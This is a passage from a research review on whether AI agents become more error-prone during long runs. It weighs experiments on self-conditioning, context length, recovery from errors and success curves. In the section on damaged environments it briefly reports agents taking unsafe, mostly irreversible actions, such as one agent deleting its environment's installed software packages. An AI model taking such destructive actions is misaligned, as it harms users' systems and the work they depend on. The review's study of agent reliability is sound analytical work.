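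The benefit of thinking also varies. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy on geometry problems from Nam and colleagues, who limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens. On competition problems from Cheng and colleagues, a single wrong draft lowered the same model's accuracy by only about three points on average. The shorter thinking, the five repetitions and the missing instruction to check the answer could each explain the difference.

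The newest models in these experiments are Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have released stronger models since. The small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that a single wrong draft may do these stronger models little harm. None of the experiments reproduces a long agent run in which a model has made dozens of its own mistakes, so it is much less clear how the stronger models would respond to that.

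### The same environment with different histories

In all the experiments so far, the past consists only of text, but an agent's mistakes also change its environment. To measure the effect of the text alone, an experimenter has to keep the damaged environment fixed and vary what the agent learns about how the damage happened.

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, which sells software for managing agents' memory, describes a benchmark that varies how much information models receive about an earlier failed run. Letta first had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt tasks in a computer terminal, and kept the runs that failed. Five stronger models then took over, starting from the files and settings that the failed run had left behind. Depending on the version, they received no information about that run, a summary of its actions, or the full list of actions.

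The agents did best with no information about the failed run, worse with the summary and worst with the full list. The tasks and environments were the same in all three versions, so neither can explain the order. The full list is much longer than the summary, so its effect could come from length as well as from the errors. The summary adds little text, so length probably doesn't explain why the agents did worse with it than with no information. But Letta reports only the order of the three versions, not their scores, so the differences may be small enough to be due to chance. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that raw histories do harm.

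Letta's headline comparison is less informative. The five models solved 26.3% of the original tasks on average, but only 11.2% when they started from a failed run. The second figure covers only tasks that gpt-4o-mini had failed. Those tasks are probably harder than the rest, which would explain part of the gap. A fair comparison would give the models those same tasks with a clean environment.

The ranking of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the original tasks with 34.8% but third when starting from failed runs, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% on the original tasks and came first when starting from failed runs. If this holds up, an analyst can't reliably infer a model's recovery rate $r$ from its error rate $a$ on clean starts, and has to measure both for every model.

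Another model made the mistakes in these histories, and they were much cruder than the ones the five agents would have made themselves. A strong agent might recognise such mistakes more easily, or it might be misled by commands it would never have typed. Letta's design also lacks a control with an equally long history of sound work. *ContinuityBench*, a framework for testing agents on interrupted tasks, comes closer to providing one. It stops a run at a chosen point, resumes it from the same environment and varies how much the agent learns about the earlier steps. An interrupted run need not contain mistakes, so using both designs on the same tasks would help separate the harm done by a record of errors from the harm done by a long record.

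## Experiments on context length without added mistakes

A longer context could raise an agent's error rate, and so break time homogeneity, even if the agent has made no mistakes. Accuracy in the running-sum task fell even with an error-free history, but the earlier answers were still part of the task. To isolate the effect of length, experimenters add irrelevant text to a problem and check whether the model solves it less often.

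### Padding a short problem

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question in short problems. The problems came from four sets: adding three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and short programming tasks. A model might fail because it can't find the facts, so they separately asked it to recite the facts and the question word for word.

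The researchers tested three kinds of filler on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: essays, blank space, and masked text, which the models could not attend to. The table shows Llama's accuracy with 30,000 tokens of filler. Its accuracy without filler varied by up to two points between versions of the experiment.

| Task | No filler | Essays | Blank space | Masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
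| Adding variables | 96.0% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.8% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Multiple choice | 63.2% | 39.0% | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 9.7% | 25.6% | 7.3% |

On the multiple-choice questions, Llama recited the problem correctly 97% of the time both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays, but its accuracy was 24 points lower with the essays. Masked text cannot distract the model, but it still increases the distance between the facts and the question. That distance does not fully explain the loss, because Llama still lost 7 to 20 points when the researchers put the blank space before the facts, so that the question followed them directly.

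On the multiple-choice questions, Llama had already lost 21 of those 24 points at 7,500 tokens. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, most of the loss may therefore occur before its first step. A comparison of early and late steps would then find little change, even though context length affects performance.

Larger commercial models were mostly less sensitive to added length. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost seven points in mathematics, three in programming, one on multiple choice and none on the variables task, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points in mathematics. A Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on multiple choice. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required format. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and their evidence for a large length effect comes mainly from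 the two small models.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes tests on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects text to put in a model's prompt, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts worsen models' performance. The company published its code but presents most results only as charts.

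In the main test, Chroma hid a sentence among essays or research papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. Accuracy fell as the surrounding text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. Context length may therefore affect some steps of an agent run much more than others.

Chroma also gave the models 306 questions about earlier conversations with a user, along with either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the models did better with the shorter version. However, length was not the only difference, because the models had to search the full history for the answer and it sometimes included misleading passages. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer. In an agent trace, a labeller might record a refusal like this as a request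 for help instead of an error.

In another test, the models had to copy a list of up to 10,000 words in which one word differed from the rest. Accuracy fell as the list got longer. But a model's output becomes part of its context as it writes, so one mistake could have led to others. This test therefore doesn't separate the effect of context length from that of self-conditioning.

### Stable averages and shorter reasoning in newer models

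Irrelevant text has less effect on the average accuracy of newer models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4, both run without reasoning.

These averages hide changes on individual questions. The researchers asked each question 20 times with the added words and 20 times without them. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 26 points on the tenth of questions where the words did the most harm, after a correction for chance, but improvements on other questions mostly offset this. Different lengths also affected different questions, as the changes in GPT-5.4's accuracy from 10 tokens of made-up words had almost no correlation with those from 10,000 (r = 0.08). A growing context could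 therefore make errors more likely at particular steps of a run without changing the average error rate.

A stable average on hard questions also doesn't show that the chance of an error on easy steps stays constant. A rise of one percentage point is small compared with GPT-5.5's error rate of about a fifth on that benchmark, but it would double the error rate of an agent that errs on 1% of its steps.

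Reasoning reduces this instability, but long contexts can also impair it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five thinking models competition mathematics problems, either alone or after a long passage of Shakespeare. All five reasoned less and were less accurate when the passage was present.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
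|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |

Most of the reduction in reasoning came after the models had found a first candidate answer, which suggests that they checked their work less. To test this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Since the model was continuing the same reasoning in both cases, the added text must have caused the difference.

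Thinking models can therefore be sensitive to length even if, as in the running-sum task, old errors do not affect them. Problem difficulty may matter too. Two of the models attempted 30 of the problems many times and lost most of their accuracy on the medium and hard ones.

Other tests of newer models found small or uncertain effects. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of questions about graphs hidden in other text, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the shortest context was already very long, so the test couldn't detect any loss at shorter lengths. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes a test closer to agent work, in which models chose tools from either a short list or one padded to 128 with unrelated tools. With the padded list, average accuracy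 fell by 2.3 points when the models called tools in a standard format and rose by 5.5 when they wrote code to call them. Each condition had only 31 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 3.2 points, and these averages are compatible with no effect.

### When longer also means more work

Many long-context benchmarks cannot show whether length itself hurts performance, because their longer versions also require more work. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. In one task, the model must track balls hidden under cups as the cups change places. The commercial models were almost perfect at finding facts in 512,000 tokens, but often did no better than simple guessing strategies on the cup task and two similar ones.

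A longer input in the cup task means more swaps, and missing one swap can make the final answer wrong. Accuracy would therefore fall with length even if the chance of mishandling each swap stayed the same. Agents in *LOCA-bench* (2026) also did worse as the description of their environment grew, but they probably also had more material to process.

Two other papers tested the amount of work and the amount of text separately. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models processed many items in one prompt. Adding irrelevant text to each item more than doubled its length, from about 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed similar for the same number of items.

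In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) argues that the number of steps, not context length, drives the decline in agents' performance. In his tests of nine mostly older models, success fell faster with the number of steps when he shortened the history. But shortening the history also removes information the agent may need, so this doesn't show that length is harmless. His forecasts multiply an average step reliability of 0.61 over the length of a task. For eight steps, this would give a success rate of about 2%, but the paper projects 42%, so the forecasts also call for caution.

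Long runs don't always lead to errors either. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier results. The model returned the correct hash in most completed runs. If every call had the same chance of an error, that chance was below about 0.35%.

### A ledger of 400 steps

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested a model on a long series of easy steps and scored the parts of each answer separately. At each step, the model received a record with a short code, two whole numbers and a random string. It had to write the number of records so far, the code in capital letters, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead of giving the sum. Duplicates appeared 5, 40, 150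 or 300 steps after the original. The model's answers, including wrong ones, stayed in its context.

The main results come from Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, with 20 runs of 400 steps on each of two computers. On the first computer, the hazard of a run's first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 (7 errors in 3,713 steps) to 0.011 afterwards (12 in 1,063). The second computer gave almost the same result. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either computer. Errors in the code or the sum remained rare, although the data do not rule out that their rate doubled.

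The hazard of recognition errors therefore rose almost sixfold, and a test of time homogeneity would reject a constant rate. But the breakdown of all recognition errors on the first computer shows that the model got worse at only some kinds of step.

| Kind of step | Errors before step 200 | Errors after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Code repeated after 5 or 40 steps | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Code repeated after 150 steps | no such steps | 20 of 80 |
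| Code repeated after 300 steps | no such steps | 8 of 80 |
| New code | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

When the original was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on. Of the 71 late errors, 28 were missed duplicates whose originals were further back. Such duplicates could only occur late in the run because enough records had to come first. If errors on new codes had stayed at one, total errors would still have risen from 8 to 33.

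The same thing can happen in any log that mixes different kinds of steps. If steps of kind $k$ have a constant error rate $h_k$ and make up a share $w_k(t)$ of the work at step $t$, the overall error rate is

$$h(t)=\sum_k w_k(t)\,h_k.$$

Suppose a coding agent makes errors on 2% of file-reading steps and 10% of file-editing steps. If 20% of its early steps and 70% of its late steps are edits, its overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 7.6%, even though its error rate on each kind of step stays the same. Running every agent on the same task doesn't remove this effect, because all the runs may move from reading to editing at about the same time. The analyst has to compare early and late steps of the same kind.

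The change in mix doesn't explain why the rate of false alarms rose from about 0.03% to 1%. In a false alarm, the model reported a new code as a duplicate. At step 300, the context is longer and a new code resembles more earlier codes by chance, so we can't tell whether length or the number of stored codes caused the rise.

The rise in hazard doesn't seem to require earlier mistakes. Serval also counted recognition errors only up to each run's first error of any kind, so that every history was free of mistakes. The hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on the first computer, and similarly on the second. Self-conditioning can't have caused these late errors, but there were very few of them, and Serval chose this check after seeing the data.

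### Irrelevant text before each step

Serval then put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record. The counter, which had been perfect, now went wrong in all 20 runs on both computers. The rate of errors in the code or sum did not clearly change.

A longer context can't explain this. The software removed each block from the history after its step, so at step 100 the block lengthened the typical prompt only from about 5,900 to 6,700 tokens. Runs without the block passed 6,700 tokens soon after step 100 and continued to step 400 without a counter error.

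A shorter block that listed the codes seen so far harmed the counter even more than the irrelevant prose did, with the first mistake typically coming at step 18 instead of step 114. But the list also cut recognition errors to about a quarter on the second computer. Serval later replaced the listed codes with irrelevant ones in the same layout, and the counter went wrong in 19 of 20 runs with either list. The layout or position of the added text may therefore matter more than its content, though the comparison was too imprecise to settle this.

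Software that starts inserting reminders or retrieved notes halfway through a run could therefore change the agent's error rate. An analyst comparing early and late steps might wrongly attribute the change to the longer context or the agent's earlier mistakes.

### A wrong value carried forward

Once the counter had gone wrong, it rarely recovered. With the irrelevant prose, 63% of counter values on the second computer were wrong, although the hazard of a first counter error was 0.7% per step. Most of the wrong values were probably carried over from earlier mistakes.

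To see how one error affects later values, Serval added 10 to a correct counter value in the model's history and left everything else unchanged. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the counter was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. In another version, where the last valid value appeared before each new record, the counter returned to the true value within two steps in all 20 runs.

If the history shows 111 instead of 101, the model writes 112 at the next step. The running-sum experiment's scoring rule would not count this as a new error, because it compares each answer with the model's own previous one. A chain in which the counter never recovers from an error describes this well, so carrying the wrong value forward is compatible with the Markov property. Self-conditioning would require more counting mistakes after the first.

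Mittal reports that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises. But he also found that agents rarely recovered from an error, so the share of wrong steps would rise even at a constant hazard, as in the two-state chain. For example, with a 2% chance of a first error at each of 30 steps and no recovery, average accuracy would fall from 90% in the first ten steps to 60% in the last ten. To measure the hazard, an analyst has to exclude errors carried forward from earlier steps.

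In a final experiment of 200 steps, Serval combined the irrelevant prose with the reminder.

| Text before each record | Runs with a wrong counter | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant prose | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Prose and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Prose and the exact reminder | 0 of 20 | 0% |

A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, 8 returned to the true value for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The exact reminders came from the experimenter's software, which always had the right value. A real agent would need its own reliable source for that value, such as a program that counts the records.

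Serval did all this work alone, on one artificial task in French, and his main results come from a small, quantised (compressed) model with thinking turned off. Larger models in the same family made far fewer recognition errors. After step 173, the hazard was 0.013 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0016 for the 14-billion and 0.0005 for the 32-billion. But the largest model made counter errors in two of its 20 runs, while the other two made none. Serval published his code and logs, so others can repeat the analysis and try the task on thinking models.

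## Error patterns in recorded agent runs

Experiments with planted errors can show that past mistakes cause new ones, but they use simple tasks or artificial histories. Recorded runs show agents making their own mistakes on more realistic work, and in most of these records errors tend to follow errors. However, these errors were not randomly assigned, and several of the patterns would appear even if past mistakes had no influence on later ones.

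### Wrong steps after wrong steps

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents built on models from six families, including Claude, GPT-5 and Qwen. In 1,851 runs the agent worked in a computer terminal, in 565 it fixed software bugs, and in 102 it analysed biological data. A step counted as an error if the agent made a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and led away from any path to a solution. Steps that only read information did not count as errors. Two people independently marked the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The terminal and software runs also have a label for every step, so they can be used to estimate transition probabilities.

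| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs that solve the task despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a single wrong step makes the next one roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. But the same figures describe an ordinary two-state Markov chain, and the ratio would be just as large if an agent that had recovered were no more likely to err than one that had never gone wrong. In the software runs, the chance $a$ of a new error is 3.0% and the chance $r$ of recovery is 59.6%, so an error lasts 1.7 steps on average, compared with 2.4 in the terminal runs.

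Differences between tasks could produce these figures even if errors had no effect on later steps. Suppose agents get half their steps wrong in 8% of runs and 1% wrong in the rest, with each step independent of the others in its run. An error would then follow 41% of wrong steps and 3.1% of correct ones, almost exactly as in the software runs. Real tasks probably don't differ this sharply, but the figures pool many tasks, models and agent frameworks without adjusting for difficulty.

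The researchers also had two language models sort 6,967 errors into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. We can't tell from this drop whether the chance of a new error changed. If agents made 150 errors in the last third for every 100 in the first, the number of new errors would be about the same in both.

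An agent can also take a correct step without being back on track. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. By the step labels, agents in error recover 42% to 60% of the time at each step, but only 30.5% of all runs with a mistake ended with the task solved. A second-order test on these labels could therefore find memory that doesn't exist, as it could with mislabelled steps.

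An older result has a different flaw, which is that it could arise even if past failures had no effect on new attempts. In tests of SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent that ran on GPT-4, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after a failed edit, according to a review of published evidence by Wang and colleagues. The second figure has to be lower if the first includes edits that worked immediately, as it seems to. Suppose every attempt has a 77.8% chance of success, and the agent gives up after about 37% of failures. Then 90.5% of edits eventually succeed, as do 57.2% of those that have already failed, no matter how many times. Edits that fail at the first attempt are probably also harder than the rest, which would lower the second figure further. Self-conditioning, where past errors make new ones more likely, might also contribute.

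### Errors that agents repair themselves

*When to Intervene?* separates new errors from continuing ones in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks, which contained 1,403 errors. An error lasts from the first wrong step until the record shows that the agent has removed the problem. Repeated failed attempts belong to the same error, but a relapse after a confirmed recovery counts as a new one. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The researchers could see the models' answers, which may have influenced them.

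The agents repaired 725 of the errors without help, including 55% of those on desktop tasks and 33% of those on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48. A constant chance of recovery per step, $r$, does not fit these figures well. If half of all repairs take at most two steps, $r$ is about 0.29 or higher, and at most about 0.1% of errors should last more than 20 steps. Yet 45% of the desktop errors were still unresolved when the run ended. Unless most of them began shortly before the end, either agents become less likely to recover as an error continues, or some errors are much harder to fix than others.

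Differences between models explain some of this variation. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. Pooling the two models makes the recovery rate seem to fall with time, just as pooling easy and hard tasks does.

The researchers also studied what happens after a successful repair by pairing each repaired error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. The agents repaired 76.0% of the later errors when both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field, and 47.5% when the types differed. The researchers suggest that an agent can reuse what it learned from the first repair. Such reuse would also violate the Markov property, but it would help the agent, because a past error would raise $r$.

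Another possible explanation is that some types of error are easier to repair than others. Suppose half of all errors are of easy types and half are of hard types, and agents repair 85% of the easy errors and 15% of the hard ones without learning anything. Since every pair starts with a repaired error, 85% of the first errors are easy. The agent then repairs 74.5% of later errors of the same type and 50% of those of an unrelated type, close to the observed rates. A better test of learning would compare the later errors with first errors of the same type in other runs. The 613 pairs also give great weight to runs with many errors, since a run with six repaired errors in a row contributes 15 pairs.

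These comparisons concern the chance of repairing an error, $r$, and are weak evidence about whether past errors raise the chance of a new one, $a$. The study compares task outcomes for 727 runs with errors. If no other runs had errors, 42% of all runs had none. Runs averaged 1.11 errors, so we would expect 33% to have none if errors fell at random on runs of equal length. Errors therefore seem to cluster in certain runs. But differences in run length, differences in task difficulty and self-conditioning would all cause clustering, and error totals per run can't distinguish these causes, as Bates and Neyman showed for accidents.

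### What failed runs have in common

Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning outside their running-sum task by reading failed runs from AgentErrorBench, where other researchers had annotated the reasons for each failure. They searched for failures in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, planned badly because of them, or misjudged its progress based on its own earlier output. They estimate that these make up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop).

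These estimates rest on the researchers' own reading of the runs, and the researchers acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. They also looked only at failed runs, but agents may repeat mistakes just as often in runs that eventually succeed. Without those runs, we can't tell whether errors became more frequent after the first one.

Some of the examples fit other explanations at least as well. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have had a constant but low chance of recovery, or become less likely to change course the longer it went on. If the shop's search engine returned nothing useful for that product, a fresh agent would have had the same trouble, and the cause would be the task's difficulty. The recorded runs show that repetition is common among failures, but not how much of it would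 disappear if the agent could not see its earlier mistakes.

Vending-Bench provides evidence against one version of the context-length explanation, that agents fail mainly because their context window overflows and drops needed information. Agents in this benchmark run a simulated vending business, making simple decisions over more than 20 million tokens per run. Vending-Bench reports that every model had runs that broke down after the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop, and that these breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up.

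Context length could still have a gradual effect, because accuracy can fall long before the window is full, as it did in the tests by Du and colleagues. The breakdowns could also come from past errors or from the time the agent has already spent in a loop. Differences between tasks probably matter less here than in most logs, since every agent runs the same kind of business.

### Repeated runs of the same task

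Comparing runs of the same task rules out lasting differences in difficulty between tasks as an explanation for the results. This matters for predicting failures, because researchers often judge a predictor by how often it gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. In a log with 50 tasks and ten runs of each, at most 2% of these comparisons involve two runs of the same task. Wang and colleagues cite a study of such data in which almost every comparison was between different tasks. Within a task, predictions made early in the run were close to chance, so the apparent signs of a failing run mostly reflected task difficulty.

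In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) used repeated runs to study how agents stray from the usual way of solving a task. In these runs, 22 models each made three attempts at the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark that uses applications such as Gmail and Notion. For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A call to any other tool was off the path. Such a call is not necessarily wrong, and a wrong call to a usual tool still counts as on the path.

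Lee focused on the 515 combinations of model and task in which some runs succeeded and others failed. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, the next call was off the path 22.7 percentage points more often if the current one was, against a baseline rate of 18.1%. Lee's regression gives every run its own baseline, so a constant tendency to use unusual tools can't produce the result, whether it comes from the model, the task or the run. This is stricter than controlling for model and task, which is how Wang and colleagues describe the comparison.

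Estimating a baseline for each run also biases the result downwards. With about 23 pairs per run, the regression would give roughly −4 points if successive calls were independent, so the real link between one off-path call and the next is probably a little stronger than 22.7 points.

The result is still compatible with a Markov chain in which off-path calls come in short stretches. An agent that opens a page with an unusual browser tool will probably use the same tool to read the next page. In a first-order chain with a coefficient of 0.227, the effect of an off-path call falls to 5.2 percentage points ($0.227^2$) after two calls and 1.2 points after three. To show self-conditioning, Lee would have to find that earlier deviations still make new ones more likely after the agent has returned to the path.

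Lee interprets the results as a gradual, self-reinforcing drift that ends in failure. The timing supports this, since the tools used in successful and failed runs did not differ detectably in the first half and differed clearly only near the end. But a run that fails before the last stages never uses the tools those stages require, which also widens the difference at the end. In Lee's example, the failed run switched to another tool for fetching web pages at its sixth step, made 32 further off-path calls and stopped without writing the required file.

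Lee also found almost no correlation between how early a run first left the path and whether it succeeded (r = −0.02). This fits better with deviations whose effect soon fades than with a lasting effect. If each deviation permanently raised the chance of more, and these led to failure, early deviations should have done more harm than late ones.

A stage of a task that requires several unusual tools could also produce a short stretch of off-path calls, and a baseline for each run does not correct for this effect. An analyst could check for it by comparing calls made at the same stage of the same task in different runs.

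### Clean and poisoned contexts

A more direct approach is to give a model the same tasks twice, once with a correct history and once with the history it produces itself. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) did this with artificial tasks of one to eight steps. At each step, the model had to choose a tool based on whether the current number was odd or even, then pass the number to that tool. The tool returned a new number using a formula the model could not see. A call was correct only if it matched a fixed reference solution.

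On six-step tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made 57% of its calls correctly when given an error-free history and 18% when given its own history. Most of this drop occurs because there is no way to recover from a mistake. An agent that fails 43% of the time at each step and never recovers will make an average of 21% of its six calls correctly, even if past mistakes don't make it worse at choosing tools.

The researchers tried to separate the harm done by a mistake from the rate of recovery. They used a three-state Markov model in which the context is clean, poisoned by a call that the software rejected, or poisoned by a wrong call that ran normally. If $p_t$ is the accuracy at step $t$ with a clean history and $x_t$ is the chance that the model's own history is poisoned, its accuracy in its own run is

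$$g_t=p_t(1-\pi x_t).$$

The severity $\pi$ is the proportion of accuracy lost when the context is poisoned, and a higher recovery rate lowers $x_t$. A model with severe but short-lived poisoning can therefore be about as accurate as one with mild but lasting poisoning.

The scoring rule made it impossible to tell whether the model recovered from its errors. After a wrong choice of tool, the next number in the reference solution depended on a formula the model had never seen, so the model had only about a one in 100,000 chance of matching it. None of the 869 calls made in a poisoned context counted as correct, and none of the 580 poisoned steps that were followed by another step led back to the reference solution. The rule forced severity to 1 and recovery to 0, so a model that corrected a fifth of its mistakes would have produced the same data as one that corrected none.

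Fitting a model does not reveal this problem. When Noorain and colleagues fitted one anyway, they got severities of 0.92 and 0.73, and the fit passed the standard checks on the computation. They expect the same difficulty in other benchmarks that compare each call with a fixed reference. It should be less serious where an agent can return to the reference by itself, by rereading a file or repeating a search.

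The researchers then rescored the saved answers, giving credit for any call that continued correctly from the model's current number, even if that number was wrong. Sinha and colleagues scored running sums in much the same way. Severity was now 0.149 for Llama-3.1-8B (89% interval 0.021 to 0.268) and 0.316 for a second small model, allam-2-7b (0.066 to 0.503). A past mistake was associated with a relative loss of about 15% in Llama's accuracy, far below the total loss that the first scoring rule implied. Recovery still could not be estimated, because the models had no way to return to the reference numbers.

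Self-conditioning may account for only part of this smaller loss. On average, poisoned calls come later in a run than clean ones, when the context is longer, and more of them come from tasks the model finds hard. The figure for allam-2-7b is especially hard to interpret because its tool choices tended to go against the odd-or-even rule. The experiment also provides little evidence about stronger models. Qwen3.6-27B, for instance, made no mistakes in 298 steps, so it never had a poisoned context.

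### A damaged environment

In these artificial tasks, the model can't reach the reference answers after a wrong number, whatever it remembers. An agent in a real environment can do similar damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they examined, three-quarters of them irreversible. One agent deleted the software packages installed in its environment, so commands that depend on them will fail for any agent, even one with no record of the deletion.

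Mistakes can make later errors more likely by damaging the environment, and comparing repeated runs of the same task doesn't rule out this explanation, because their environments can diverge after the start. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of on-track steps in an intact environment and 15% in a damaged one, and half of its mistakes leave damage that remains after it gets back on track. Just after its first recovery, its average error rate is 10%, double that of an agent that has not erred on the same task, even though the text of the earlier mistake has no effect.

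Such damage violates the Markov property of the two-state model just as self-conditioning does, because the label "on track" doesn't record it, and forecasts that ignore the history go wrong in the same way. But the remedies differ. Deleting the failed attempt from the context leaves the packages missing, while restoring the environment brings them back but leaves the record of the mistake in the context.

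A bad decision can make later steps harder without damaging anything. Two agents might start the same programming task in the same way, but then one uses an existing library and the other decides to write its own. If the second agent makes more errors from then on, its earlier decision is the cause, but another agent that took over the half-written code would face the same difficulties. Lee's separate baseline for each run removes only differences that last for the whole run. Lee also acknowledges that something unrecorded in a run might affect both the choice of tools and success.

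Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the environment is rarely the original source of failure. They had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on questions that required looking up information. The original fault lay in the agents' goals, plans, knowledge or other working information in 71 runs, and in files, services or other parts of the environment in only two. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough to correct it in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

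Judging by those 56 runs, many failures would recur from a clean start, which suggests that they come from the task and the model rather than from accumulated mistakes. But an agent that looks up facts can do little damage, so the environment may matter much more for agents that edit code or administer a computer. The study also relies on one model's judgement and includes only failures.

An ordinary log rarely separates the effect of seeing a past mistake from the effect of the damage it caused, because the mistake both appears in the transcript and changes the files. Letta's benchmark came closer by having agents take over a damaged environment with or without a record of how the damage happened. Logs can provide a similar comparison when the software around an agent deletes old turns but leaves the files alone. If the error rate stays high after an old mistake leaves the context, the environment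 or the task is a more likely cause than self-conditioning.

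## Success curves and repeated runs as evidence on changing failure rates

Many benchmarks publish only whether each run succeeded, without a record of its steps. Some researchers have tried to infer how an agent's failure rate changes during a task by plotting success rates against the time a person needs for each task. The best-known data come from METR, a research non-profit. Its tasks, mostly in software engineering, take people from a second to about 30 hours. Each language model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and the researchers fit a falling curve to the success rates (METR, 2026). The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

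The data behind a success curve show that a run failed, but not when it went wrong. The points on the curve also come from different tasks. The success rate at ten minutes is measured on ten-minute tasks, not on the first ten minutes of longer ones.

### A constant chance of failure per human minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. With a hazard of $\lambda$ per human minute and a 50% time horizon of $T_{50}$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

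$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

If the hazard is constant, the time horizon works like a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks completes 64% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He judged that his one-parameter curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve, but he did not compare them formally.

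Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

Human success rates did not follow this pattern. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and still more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, because he halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it, so the gap is wider than he thought.)

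### Weibull fits and the apparent decline

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if $\kappa=1$, rises with $t$ if $\kappa>1$ and falls with $t$ if $\kappa<1$. With $\kappa=0.6$, the hazard drops by 24% each time $t$ doubles.

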